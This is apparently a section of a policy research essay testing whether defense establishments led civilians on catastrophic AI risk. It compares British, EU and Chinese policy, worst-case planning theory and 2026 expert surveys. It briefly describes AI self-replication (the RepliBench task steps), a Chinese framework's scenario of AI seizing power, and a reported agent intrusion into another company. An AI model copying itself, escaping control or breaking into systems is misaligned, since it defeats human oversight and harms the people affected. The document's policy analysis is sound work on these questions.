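Civilian officials put AGI into British government policy in September 2021. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small unit shared by the departments for business and for culture and digital affairs, wrote the *National AI Strategy*. In a sentence that people who work on AI risk have often quoted since, the government commits to taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning the risk of losing control of a misaligned system.

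In context, the sentence looks more cautious. Officials wrote that they were focusing first on existing AI systems, and that serious problems could arrive well before any system "wakes up". But they took the "firm stance" that the government had to watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a "human-aligned direction". In 2016 the White House had also wanted to watch for AGI, but the British officials considered the possibility a reason to begin work.

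The Office for Artificial Intelligence was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across government, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would also monitor AI progress more closely and work with defense, national security and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The strategy gave this work no separate budget and gave officials no power over AI companies, so it passes only the test of naming the danger. The civilian unit was leading, since it coordinated the assessment and defense was one of its partners.

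The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) followed the civilian strategy by nine months and promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise". This is stronger language than the civilian strategy used, but because it came later, it is not good evidence that the defense establishment engaged first. Defense officials most likely adapted a civilian text. The sentence opens with a promise to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats", and those exact words are in the civilian strategy's section on long-term AI risk. The ministry also presented its document as a key part of the national strategy.

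The ministry did not develop the idea of existential risk much further. In the section on deterrence, it wrote that AI, as an enabling technology, "is not itself a threat", and that the danger came from adversaries who would exploit it. That describes misuse reasonably well, but it doesn't fit AGI that pursues its own goals.

The defense strategy is more detailed on military dangers. The ministry expected some systems to malfunction, especially if governments lowered safety standards in the rush to field them. Others might work as designed but interact in unexpected ways. Less human involvement in operations could shift the threshold for conflict and create "spirals of violence and escalation". The ministry proposed codes of conduct and wanted to discuss safety with potential adversaries, much as Richard Danzig had advised the Pentagon in 2018.

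In June 2022, four months before the Pentagon made a similar commitment, Britain also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times, however it used AI. The British wording is looser, because ministers could keep general political control while machines carried out some steps, whereas the American text requires a human in the loop at every critical step.

Civilians also helped develop the principles for military AI that the ministry published on the same day as the strategy. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government data-ethics team, developed them in partnership with the ministry, according to the unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues (2022) welcomed the commitments to look for risks and to test systems thoroughly. These researchers came from three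 civilian institutes, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### The AI Safety Institute

Britain began to spend heavily on catastrophic AI risk in 2023. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, and in June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry.

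Security officials were involved from early on. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, along with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute. The intelligence agencies thus played a larger part in creating the institute than the armed forces did, but a science minister was responsible for it.

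Before the summit, the UK government published a paper on the future risks of the most capable AI. The paper described five scenarios for 2030 and argued that the breadth of a model's abilities was a poor guide to its danger. A model could be powerful or risky without being AGI, depending on what it could do and how people used it. Officials could therefore prepare for dangerous models without settling when AGI would arrive, an argument that had held back earlier policy. Scenarios have since become a normal planning tool on the civilian side. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports on a newer set, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off, that officials want the whole government to use as a shared baseline.

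The institute's research deals directly with loss of control. In April 2025 its staff published RepliBench, a set of tasks to measure whether a model could spread copies of itself. To do that, an AI agent would have to obtain money and computing power, copy the files that contain the model, install them on another machine and keep the copy running. The researchers tested each step separately to see which ones models could not yet do.

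In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and planned closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. Despite the new name, the institute stayed in the science department, and the military joined as a partner more than a year after the institute had started testing models.

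However, the institute cannot stop a model. The government said when founding the institute that it was not a regulator, and companies have given it access voluntarily. Britain therefore passes the tests of naming loss of control as a danger and paying for research on it, but it has no binding rule or power of refusal.

The Ministry of Defence continued to work on the military dangers of AI, often with civilian departments. In March 2024 its AI unit and the Foreign Office commissioned RAND Europe to study the strategic risks of military AI. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* repeated the principle that the armed forces can never delegate accountability to a machine.

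In a guest commentary for RUSI, a London think tank on defense and security, a former defense secretary retiring from the House of Lords has since gone much further, comparing the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear war and calling for a ban on developing it. The commentary also recalls that the former secretary regarded nuclear war as the greatest threat to humanity while in government. This is a personal view from someone no longer in office, and the recollection gives no reason to think the ministry was preparing for superintelligence at the time.

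### The European Parliament's warning

The EU is the clearest test of what happens without a defense ministry. Its treaties leave national security to the member states. It has an agency that helps their armed forces cooperate and, since 2021, a fund for joint weapons research, but it commands no standing army. If attention to catastrophic AI risk depended on military planners, the EU should have been late to take up the issue.

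The European Parliament was early, at least in naming the danger. In January 2015 its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI. The members were mostly concerned with civil law, such as who should pay when a self-driving car or a surgical robot injures someone. But the draft report that Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, presented in May 2016 also warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and that, unless people prepared, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its creation and even "ensure the survival of the species".

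The draft came more than four months before the White House report and named both loss of control and existential risk, but legislators later cut most of that passage. The resolution that the Parliament adopted in February 2017, by 396 votes to 123, kept only its statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The non-binding resolution asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for rules on liability and a European agency for robotics. An annex advised designers to build in kill switches.

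In September 2018 the Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but this call was also not binding. In 2021 a binding EU law created the European Defence Fund and barred it from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for defensive systems. The rule covers only the fund's money, so national armies can still pay for such weapons. But civilian institutions wrote it, three years before the British ministry's directive.

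### How the AI Act came to cover systemic risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft barely addressed catastrophic risk. It regulated AI by use, so software that screened job applicants or controlled a medical device would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach works for systems built for one purpose, but it works badly for general-purpose models because their developers cannot know in advance everything that customers will do with them.

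National governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the EU's AI Act in 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament went further and adopted a version in June 2023 that imposed duties on the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November. They wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. In December the negotiators compromised on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk".

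The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most advanced abilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on those models. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's introduction gives examples including help with biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and control problems arising from misalignment. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

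Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can comply. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio was among those in charge of the safety chapter. Companies that sign the code must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

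The duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, have it withdrawn from the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission, a civilian body, therefore holds a legal power over advanced commercial models that no American or British agency had when the AI Act passed. The power is only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how willing the Commission will be to use it.

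The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the Commission could not act under it if a targeting system went wrong. The Pentagon's directive has the opposite scope, binding the military but not companies.

The EU borrowed a good deal of its concern from countries with large defense establishments, and the Act itself refers to "international approaches" to the dangers of advanced models. But the ideas had come mainly from AI researchers, nonprofits and civilian officials. The Parliament's 2016 draft also appeared too early to have copied any American policy on superintelligence.

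The EU's member states have defense ministries, but there is no public sign that any of them pressed for the rules on systemic risk, and the French government was among those trying to weaken the rules. France's defense ethics committee did advise against fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021, and such work may have shaped what French diplomats said about weapons.

### Chinese civilian bodies on loss of control

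Chinese policy on AI has used the word "controllable" for years. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its AI development plan of July 2017 that the technology would be safe, reliable and controllable. This promise is hard to interpret because "controllable" can also describe technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, or that the authorities can supervise. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an English translation can make an ordinary statement about cybersecurity look like a warning about runaway AI.

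China's later documents are less ambiguous. In September 2021, the month Britain published its national strategy, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI. The norms require that people be able to halt an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. The government repeated the point in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out what it wanted from other countries. A few weeks later a vice minister of science represented China at Bletchley Park, where the country joined Britain, the United States, the EU and others in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI.

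The most explicit text came from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 described a future risk that AI would acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from humans. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control a basic principle and gave more attention to AI's potential to spread knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. Both versions are voluntary guidance, though TC260 also writes the technical standards that regulators use.

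The Cyberspace Administration has a stronger power under rules that took effect in August 2023, more than two months before Biden's executive order. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and register the system, which in practice lets officials keep a chatbot off the market. They have mainly used the process to control political content. They could also use it to block a dangerous model, although it was not designed for that purpose.

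Foreign policy followed a similar pattern. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Beijing announced that its delegation included the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, but did not mention the defense ministry. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

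### What Chinese military scholars have written

By 2016, writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) were discussing one kind of loss of control. Elsa Kania described their debate in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for CNAS. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College had argued that combat would become too fast for human minds, and commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines. He called this point a "singularity", the term Vinge had used for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but Chen meant a change in warfare that China had to be ready for.

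Other Chinese defense experts have been more worried about whether the technology will work. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that the experts doubted the PLA had good enough data, sensors and networks. Many thought commanders could not yet trust AI systems, and some feared that AI would speed up a crisis. In July 2025 the PLA's official newspaper carried an article warning that humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and calling for more research on the law and ethics of using them. These concerns about failure and escalation resemble what American military writers were publishing.

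The nearest official equivalent is in a paper that Chinese diplomats gave to the United Nations in April 2018. They proposed to define an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention, kills indiscriminately, cannot be stopped after launch, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would need all five features to meet the definition. The last two describe loss of control well. But hardly any military would want a weapon with all five, so a ban on that basis would leave China free to build most of the autonomous weapons that worry its rivals. The British definition of 2011 had a similar effect.

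No known PLA text is comparable to TC260's passage on AI seizing power. This is weaker evidence that the PLA has not engaged with the risk than a similar absence would be in Washington, where Congress holds hearings, watchdogs publish audits and former officials write books. PLA scholars publish what editors and censors allow, and the military's rules and internal studies are mostly secret. In 2023 the main Chinese database of academic journals also cut some foreign subscribers' access to part of its collection. Translators choose which articles English readers see, and they may prefer the startling ones.

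Civilian and military work in China is also hard to separate. China encourages civilian and military researchers to share technology, and the British Ministry of Defence concluded in 2022 that there was no clear line between the country's civilian and military economies. A scientist on a civilian committee may also advise the military. So although civilian bodies were the first to warn publicly about loss of control, it does not follow that the PLA had ignored it.

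### Who was first on loss of control

The table applies the four tests to loss of control of advanced AI, the danger for which the hypothesis fits Britain, the European Union and China least well.

| Test | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named it officially | Office for Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Parliament's legal affairs committee, 2016 (draft) | Science ministry's expert committee, 2021 |
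| Paid for research | Civilian taskforce, 2023 | European Commission, by 2025 | No clear first |
| Made a binding rule | Nobody | EU legislators, 2024 | Nobody, on the public record |
| Could refuse or change a system | Nobody | European Commission, from August 2026 | Internet regulator, 2023 (mainly for political content) |
| Effect on the hypothesis | Counts against it: the defense ministry was strong but followed civilians | Counts against it: there was no defense ministry, yet the law is the strictest | Counts weakly against it: the military debate is mostly closed |

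## Does a habit of worst-case planning explain the difference?

Worst-case planning means choosing a policy based on the worst plausible outcome instead of the most likely or average one. This habit is a common explanation among people who believe that defense establishments took AI catastrophes seriously before civilian ministries did. Officers spend much of their careers preparing for wars that will probably never happen, so preparing for a strange and unlikely danger should come more easily to them than to a trade official.

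Defense planners do habitually prepare for the worst case, and this helps explain why the Pentagon had a rule on autonomous weapons by 2012. It explains much less of the rest of the record. Planners still have to decide which outcomes are plausible and which of those is worst, and defense officials have often decided that the worst is defeat by a rival.

### From war games to budgets

The hypothesis is that worst-case planning lets military officers start work on severe but improbable dangers while civilian regulators are still collecting evidence. Training and war games teach officers to imagine disasters. The services then promote people who are ready for them, and legislators pay for forces that may never fight. Civilian regulators usually have to show that a harm is likely and that preventing it is worth the cost.

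In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the officer's outlook the "military mind". He described officers as pessimists who judge a foreign country by what its forces could do, whatever its leaders say they intend. According to the journalist Robert Kaplan's *Looking the World in the Eye*, Huntington thought military leaders had to anticipate the "irrationality, weakness, and evil in human nature". This outlook is good preparation for dealing with a hostile government, but it is less obviously useful for dealing with a machine that has learned the wrong goal, which can happen without anyone being evil or even careless.

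War games have a similar limit. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that officers at the Naval War College had played through a war with Japan so often that nothing in the real one surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. The games had not prepared them for a tactic that none of the players had thought of.

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, did more than anyone to make detailed study of disaster respectable. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* includes a table of possible outcomes that range from two million American dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Many readers found this monstrous, but Kahn argued that the outcomes differed enormously, so officials who refused to think about them would miss chances to save lives.

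Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer that would destroy all human life if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. It might deter an attack better than any other weapon, but Kahn rejected it because if deterrence failed even once, the machine would automatically kill everyone. He judged it by its worst outcome rather than by how rarely that outcome would occur. This may be the closest a defense analyst of the period came to worrying about a machine that could end humanity, though Kahn's machine would have done exactly what its builders wanted.

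Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, made it a rule to plan for the worst case when deciding how many weapons to buy. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. In that case, a surprise attack would hit America's missiles, command posts, factories and cities with full force, and the surviving weapons would still have to be able to destroy Soviet society. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, although McNamara thought that 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population and wreck half of Soviet industry. He doubted that the Soviet Union was trying to build a force that could disarm the United States, but he thought it hardly mattered, because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate either way.

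The same reasoning appears in Pentagon budgets. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a mid-1960s memo on nuclear forces, gives special attention to threats greater than those the intelligence agencies had forecast, because the Soviet Union might copy recent American advances. It still recommends spending about $27 billion over five years, when the armed services had asked for about $51 billion. Pentagon officials and the armed services were both planning for the worst, but they disagreed by a factor of almost two about what that required.

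### What civilian regulators have to prove

The idea that civilian agencies need evidence of a risk before they act has some basis in American law. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, tried to cut the legal limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown that workers faced a significant risk at ten parts per million. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justified its costs, but the order exempted most rules about military functions.

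Ashton Carter did not have to estimate how often autonomous weapons would fail, or how much harm a failure would do, before he signed Directive 3000.09. This is the strongest example in support of the worst-case planning hypothesis. But the directive binds only the Pentagon, and civilian departments can also give orders to their own staff without a cost-benefit study. The comparison with civilian departments would be fairer if the Pentagon had tried to regulate private companies.

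Some civilian agencies also plan for the worst. Nuclear safety regulators make power companies design reactors to survive severe accidents that will probably never happen. NIST's advice to stop work when catastrophic risks are present does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Arguments over thinking in possibilities

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, gives the fullest defense of worst-case planning in *Worst Cases* (2005). He distinguishes probabilistic thinking, which focuses on how likely a disaster such as a nuclear meltdown is, from "possibilistic" thinking, which focuses first on what would happen if it occurred. According to a review that the book's publisher quotes, Clarke considered most government disaster policy probabilistic.

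This fits the hypothesis for civilian agencies. But Clarke thought ordinary people reason about worst cases every day, so he was not describing a military specialty. He also didn't want officials to abandon probability, and in an interview about the book he proposed using probabilistic and worst-case thinking to balance each other.

An earlier book by Clarke, *Mission Improbable*, warns against taking disaster plans at face value. It describes how organizations write "fantasy documents" for events such as a huge oil spill or a nuclear war, mainly to reassure the public and with little evidence that the plans would work. A defense ministry with a plan for every catastrophe may therefore be less prepared than it looks.

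In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) argues that the habit itself is dangerous because it replaces probability with imagination. A lack of evidence no longer gives people a reason for doubt, because they can fill the gap with whatever they imagine. They then feel they can't wait for proof and act as if an attack were imminent, which may provoke one.

Some people who teach officers share part of this concern. In *The Danger of False Peril* (2016), published in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Andrew Stigler of the Naval War College warns against exaggerating threats. He begins with the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". Some estimates put the deaths from a nuclear war between the two countries above 200 million. Kennedy accepted those odds to get Soviet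 missiles out of Cuba, which shows that a leader who fears one danger can take enormous risks of another.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, made a related argument in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Precautions have risks of their own, so a rule of always avoiding the worst outcome can forbid every option. Sunstein thought planning around the worst outcome made sense mainly when nobody could estimate the probabilities, the outcome was catastrophic, and avoiding it did not require giving up too much.

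Sunstein also pointed out that governments apply worst-case thinking selectively. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that the government had to treat even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as a certainty. The same administration would not reason this way about climate change. Cheney had once been defense secretary, which should have made him prone to worst-case thinking if the hypothesis is right, but he and his colleagues did not fear every low-probability catastrophe equally.

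### Why the habit missed advanced AI

McNamara limited his rule to worst cases that were "plausible". Similarly, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a Pentagon document, bases the size of the nuclear force on the worst conditions that planners could "reasonably" postulate. Planners need such a limit because they could imagine endless disasters, but it means that officials judge probability before worst-case planning starts.

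For a long time, defense planners did not consider loss of control of advanced AI plausible enough to plan for. JASON dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI in 2017, and the 2014 edition of the British military's forecast did not include an uncontrollable AI among its sudden shocks. Planners readily accepted that weapons could fire at the wrong target, because that had already happened.

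A habit of worst-case planning can explain how thoroughly a defense ministry prepares for a danger it already believes in, but not why it came to believe in it. To judge whether the danger was real, military planners mostly relied on the same computer scientists as the White House did.

### What military organizations do instead

Other scholars doubt the first half of this argument, that military life makes people face up to disaster. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, tests the theory of normal accidents against the safety record of American nuclear forces. In one incident, on the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, a different alarm went off at Volk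 Field in Wisconsin, where pilots believed that war had begun and started to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Planners had installed the sabotage alarm because they expected Soviet agents to strike just before an attack, and this precaution nearly contributed to a different catastrophe. Sagan also found that military units concealed or played down accidents, and that investigators tended to blame the operators instead of the system's design. An organization that handles accidents this way will learn little from its own warnings, even if its officers are good at imagining what an enemy might do.

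In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen of MIT compared the British, French and German armed forces between the world wars. He argued that military organizations tend to prefer the offensive, partly because attacking lets them follow their own plan instead of responding to an enemy's. Offensive plans also justify larger forces and more independence from politicians. Posen thought that militaries rarely changed their doctrine on their own, and that it often took frightened civilians to make them change.

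Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, explains how careers and budgets shape the threats that officers see. Officers have one main employer for their skills, whereas a government lawyer can move to a private firm. Most officers also have to retire in middle age because there are few senior posts, so a growing military can save their careers. In this account, officers gain more pay and promotion from a larger military than from a better-prepared one. A study that Van Evera cites found that in every year from the Second World War to about 1971, the American services asked for 25% to 35% more money than the president and Congress thought adequate.

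He gives several examples of services choosing the threat that suited them. In the late 1950s, the Air Force wanted more missiles, and its intelligence branch estimated a larger Soviet missile lead than Army or Navy intelligence did. In *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, a WGBH interview for a television history, McNamara recalled the same dispute and contrasted the Air Force's estimate with one from the CIA. The Army, which operated missile defenses, was less willing than the other services to limit them and more willing to limit the Air Force's and Navy's nuclear weapons.

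Officers can also fail to prepare for a real danger when preparing would disrupt their plans. In the 1930s, the Royal Air Force preferred bombers and resisted civilian demands for more fighters. As late as May 1940, according to Van Evera, its senior staff tried to close the production lines for the Spitfires and Hurricanes that won the Battle of Britain a few months later. In the 1960s, many American Air Force officers knew that a proposed aircraft, the RS-70, had serious faults. They kept quiet because contradicting their chief of staff would have ended their careers, and Congress almost forced the administration to build the aircraft.

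Van Evera's evidence is strongest for imperial Germany and Japan, and he considers the United States a mild case at most. He also rejects the old accusation that soldiers want war, because American officers have been no keener on it than civilians since 1945. Huntington had argued that officers were more cautious about war than politicians, and Van Evera concedes that neither he nor Huntington had surveyed all the cases.

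These scholars accept that officers plan for terrible events, but they argue that an officer's worst case is usually an enemy's strength, which is a reason to buy more weapons. A flaw in the military's own technology is instead a reason to slow down or spend less. If they are right, defense officials should be quick to see how a rival might use AI and slower to see how their own AI might escape control. The Pentagon's early work on autonomous weapons is the main evidence against this view, because the danger it addressed came from American machines.

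### How a rival changes the worst case

To see how the two ways of deciding differ, suppose a government has to choose between fielding a powerful AI system quickly and fielding it cautiously. The numbers are invented and stand for losses of any kind.

| Choice | Loss if the machine fails | Loss if it works | Average loss at a 1% chance of failure | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move fast | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
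| Be cautious | 100 | 15 | about 16 | 100 |

An option's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Caution has an expected loss of about 16 (1% of 100 plus 99% of 15) and moving fast has an expected loss of 10, so a cost-benefit analyst would reject caution. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and chooses caution, because its worst loss is 100 and the worst loss from moving fast is 1,000.

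This supports the hypothesis, but the disagreement depends on the chance of failure being very low. Above about 1.6%, where the two choices have the same expected loss, the cost-benefit analyst also prefers caution. At 10%, the expected loss is 100 for moving fast and 23.5 for caution. An official who thinks an AI disaster is fairly likely can therefore want precautions without a habit of worst-case planning.

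Suppose that caution gives a rival time to build a decisive system first, and that this would mean a loss of 900. The worst loss from caution rises from 100 to 900, which is still less than the 1,000 from moving fast, so the worst-case planner remains cautious. If the rival's success would instead mean a loss of 1,100, the same rule leads the planner to move fast.

The worst-case planner's choice depends entirely on whether losing to a rival counts as a loss of 900 or 1,100, and nobody can measure that loss accurately enough to tell the two apart. The worst-case rule also gives no weight to how likely the rival is to win. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of failing, and caution gives the rival a 1% chance of winning, with a loss of 1,100 if it does. The expected loss is then about 34 from caution and 100 from speed. The cost-benefit analyst now chooses caution and the worst-case planner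 chooses speed, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

People who fear AI and people who fear losing an AI race can both claim to be planning for the worst. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. That ranking is compatible with worst-case planning if the Pentagon thought defeat was the greater disaster.

### What national security practitioners fear

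If the hypothesis is right, individuals who have worked in defense should, like defense institutions, worry more about AI catastrophes than those who have not. The most relevant evidence is a survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, and published in September 2026. They invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15. Most respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the president's executive office, and many had worked in more than one place.

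The respondents took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more. The estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misstates the median by saying that 33% of respondents "expected" this to happen.

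They were less worried about mass death. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% gave at least a 5% chance. Most thought the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years was below 1%. They must have expected that people could lose control of AI in many ways that would not kill millions, or else understood the two questions very differently.

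The most widely quoted result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the limit they thought society should accept in return for leadership in AI. This figure covers only 56 people, because many respondents did not give a definite answer to both questions. Of those 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit, and 16% chose the same range for both, so some of the 16% could have thought the risk was slightly below the limit. The survey therefore shows that many practitioners thought the risk was already too high, but it does not clearly show that most did.

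The limits themselves do not look like worst-case planning. Of the respondents, 35% would accept a risk of less than 1%, 26% would accept 5% or more (including 12% who would accept 20% or more), and 24% felt too uncertain to give a number. A strict worst-case planner would not accept any of these risks of catastrophe in exchange for economic and strategic benefits. On speed versus safety, 38% wanted an even balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed.

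Their ranking of threats is closer to what Van Evera's theory would predict. Adversaries' misuse of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons, was a top-three threat for 72% of respondents, while only 39% ranked people gradually ceding control to AI that highly. But respondents also worried about their own side's systems going wrong. Their greatest concern about military uses was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could manage, which ranked above the loss of American technological superiority. The 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons feared accidental use more than a deliberate attack.

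The respondents had a low opinion of the institutions around them. Many said in written answers that the national security community underestimated how fast AI was improving, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." If military habits led these institutions to prepare early for AI, people who had spent a decade inside them should have had more confidence in those preparations.

### Problems with the survey as a test

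The survey cannot show how common these views are. The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting people through professional networks and asking them to suggest others. People who already worry about AI are more likely to be in such networks and to spend 30 to 50 minutes on a questionnaire about it, even for the $150 that IST offered. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so their worry may have come from studying AI rather than from any background in defense.

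The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in the project. It also campaigns on the subject, and in October 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The funding is a reason to look closely at the choice of questions and at which results the press release emphasized, though it does not mean that the answers are false.

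The timing of the survey in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) also matters. Respondents began answering soon after the announcement of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and finished just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. A survey a month later might have found more concern about loss of control.

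The most serious problem for testing the hypothesis is that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not put the same questions to a matching group of civilian regulators. High levels of concern among defense and security people could reflect a habit of worst-case planning, but it may also be that everyone who follows AI is concerned.

### Civilian experts were worried too

Other polls from 2026 suggest that the concern was widespread. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a poll of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute ran the poll in May and June, while the IST survey was open, and two of its staff co-wrote the IST report.

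The forecasters considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That is about 800 million people, some 80 times IST's threshold. The median AI expert gave it a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress was slow until 2030, and a 5% chance if it was rapid. In the IST survey, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to a catastrophe that killed 10 million. The questions are too different for a precise comparison, but the national security practitioners do not appear to have been more worried than the AI experts, and may have been less worried.

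The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median AI expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Greater concern here seems to go with knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting, which people can have without a military career.

Foreign policy experts were pessimistic as well. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal found that only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep pace with AI by 2035. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) did not report estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, so its respondents can't be compared with IST's on that measure.

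One hint that security specialists differ from other experts comes from the IST survey. Of those who answered its section on chemical and biological weapons, 33% thought AI was already making biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. At the survey's launch, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said this was more agreement than she usually heard from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience, Mauro reports.

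A habit of imagining the worst could explain that difference, but so could ignorance of how hard the laboratory work is. Several respondents wrote that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen was a bigger obstacle than designing one. Only 25 people answered this section of the survey, and Hopkins compared their answers with her own conversations, not with a second survey.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) may already have better evidence in its survey data. The appendices of its report do not give results by department, but IST has invited other researchers to analyze the data, so someone could compare the roughly 45 respondents who had worked at the Pentagon with those who had not. A comparison with the Commerce Department would be much weaker, because only about nine respondents had ever worked there.

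## What else could explain it?

Defense bodies differ from civilian ministries in more than their habit of planning for the worst. They have bigger budgets, broader legal missions and foreign rivals to worry about. Some of their leaders came from the small community of researchers who study human extinction, and Congress passes a major bill about them every year. Any of these differences could have led defense officials to consider catastrophic AI risk without that habit.

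A good explanation also has to account for why the Pentagon addressed faulty weapons early, while civilian bodies were usually the first to address loss of control.

### Money and expertise

An agency that pays for a technology tends to employ people who understand it and hears about its faults early. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the president's defense request at about $1.07 trillion. The Commerce Department's AI testing center receives $10 million a year, roughly a thousandth of 1% of that amount.

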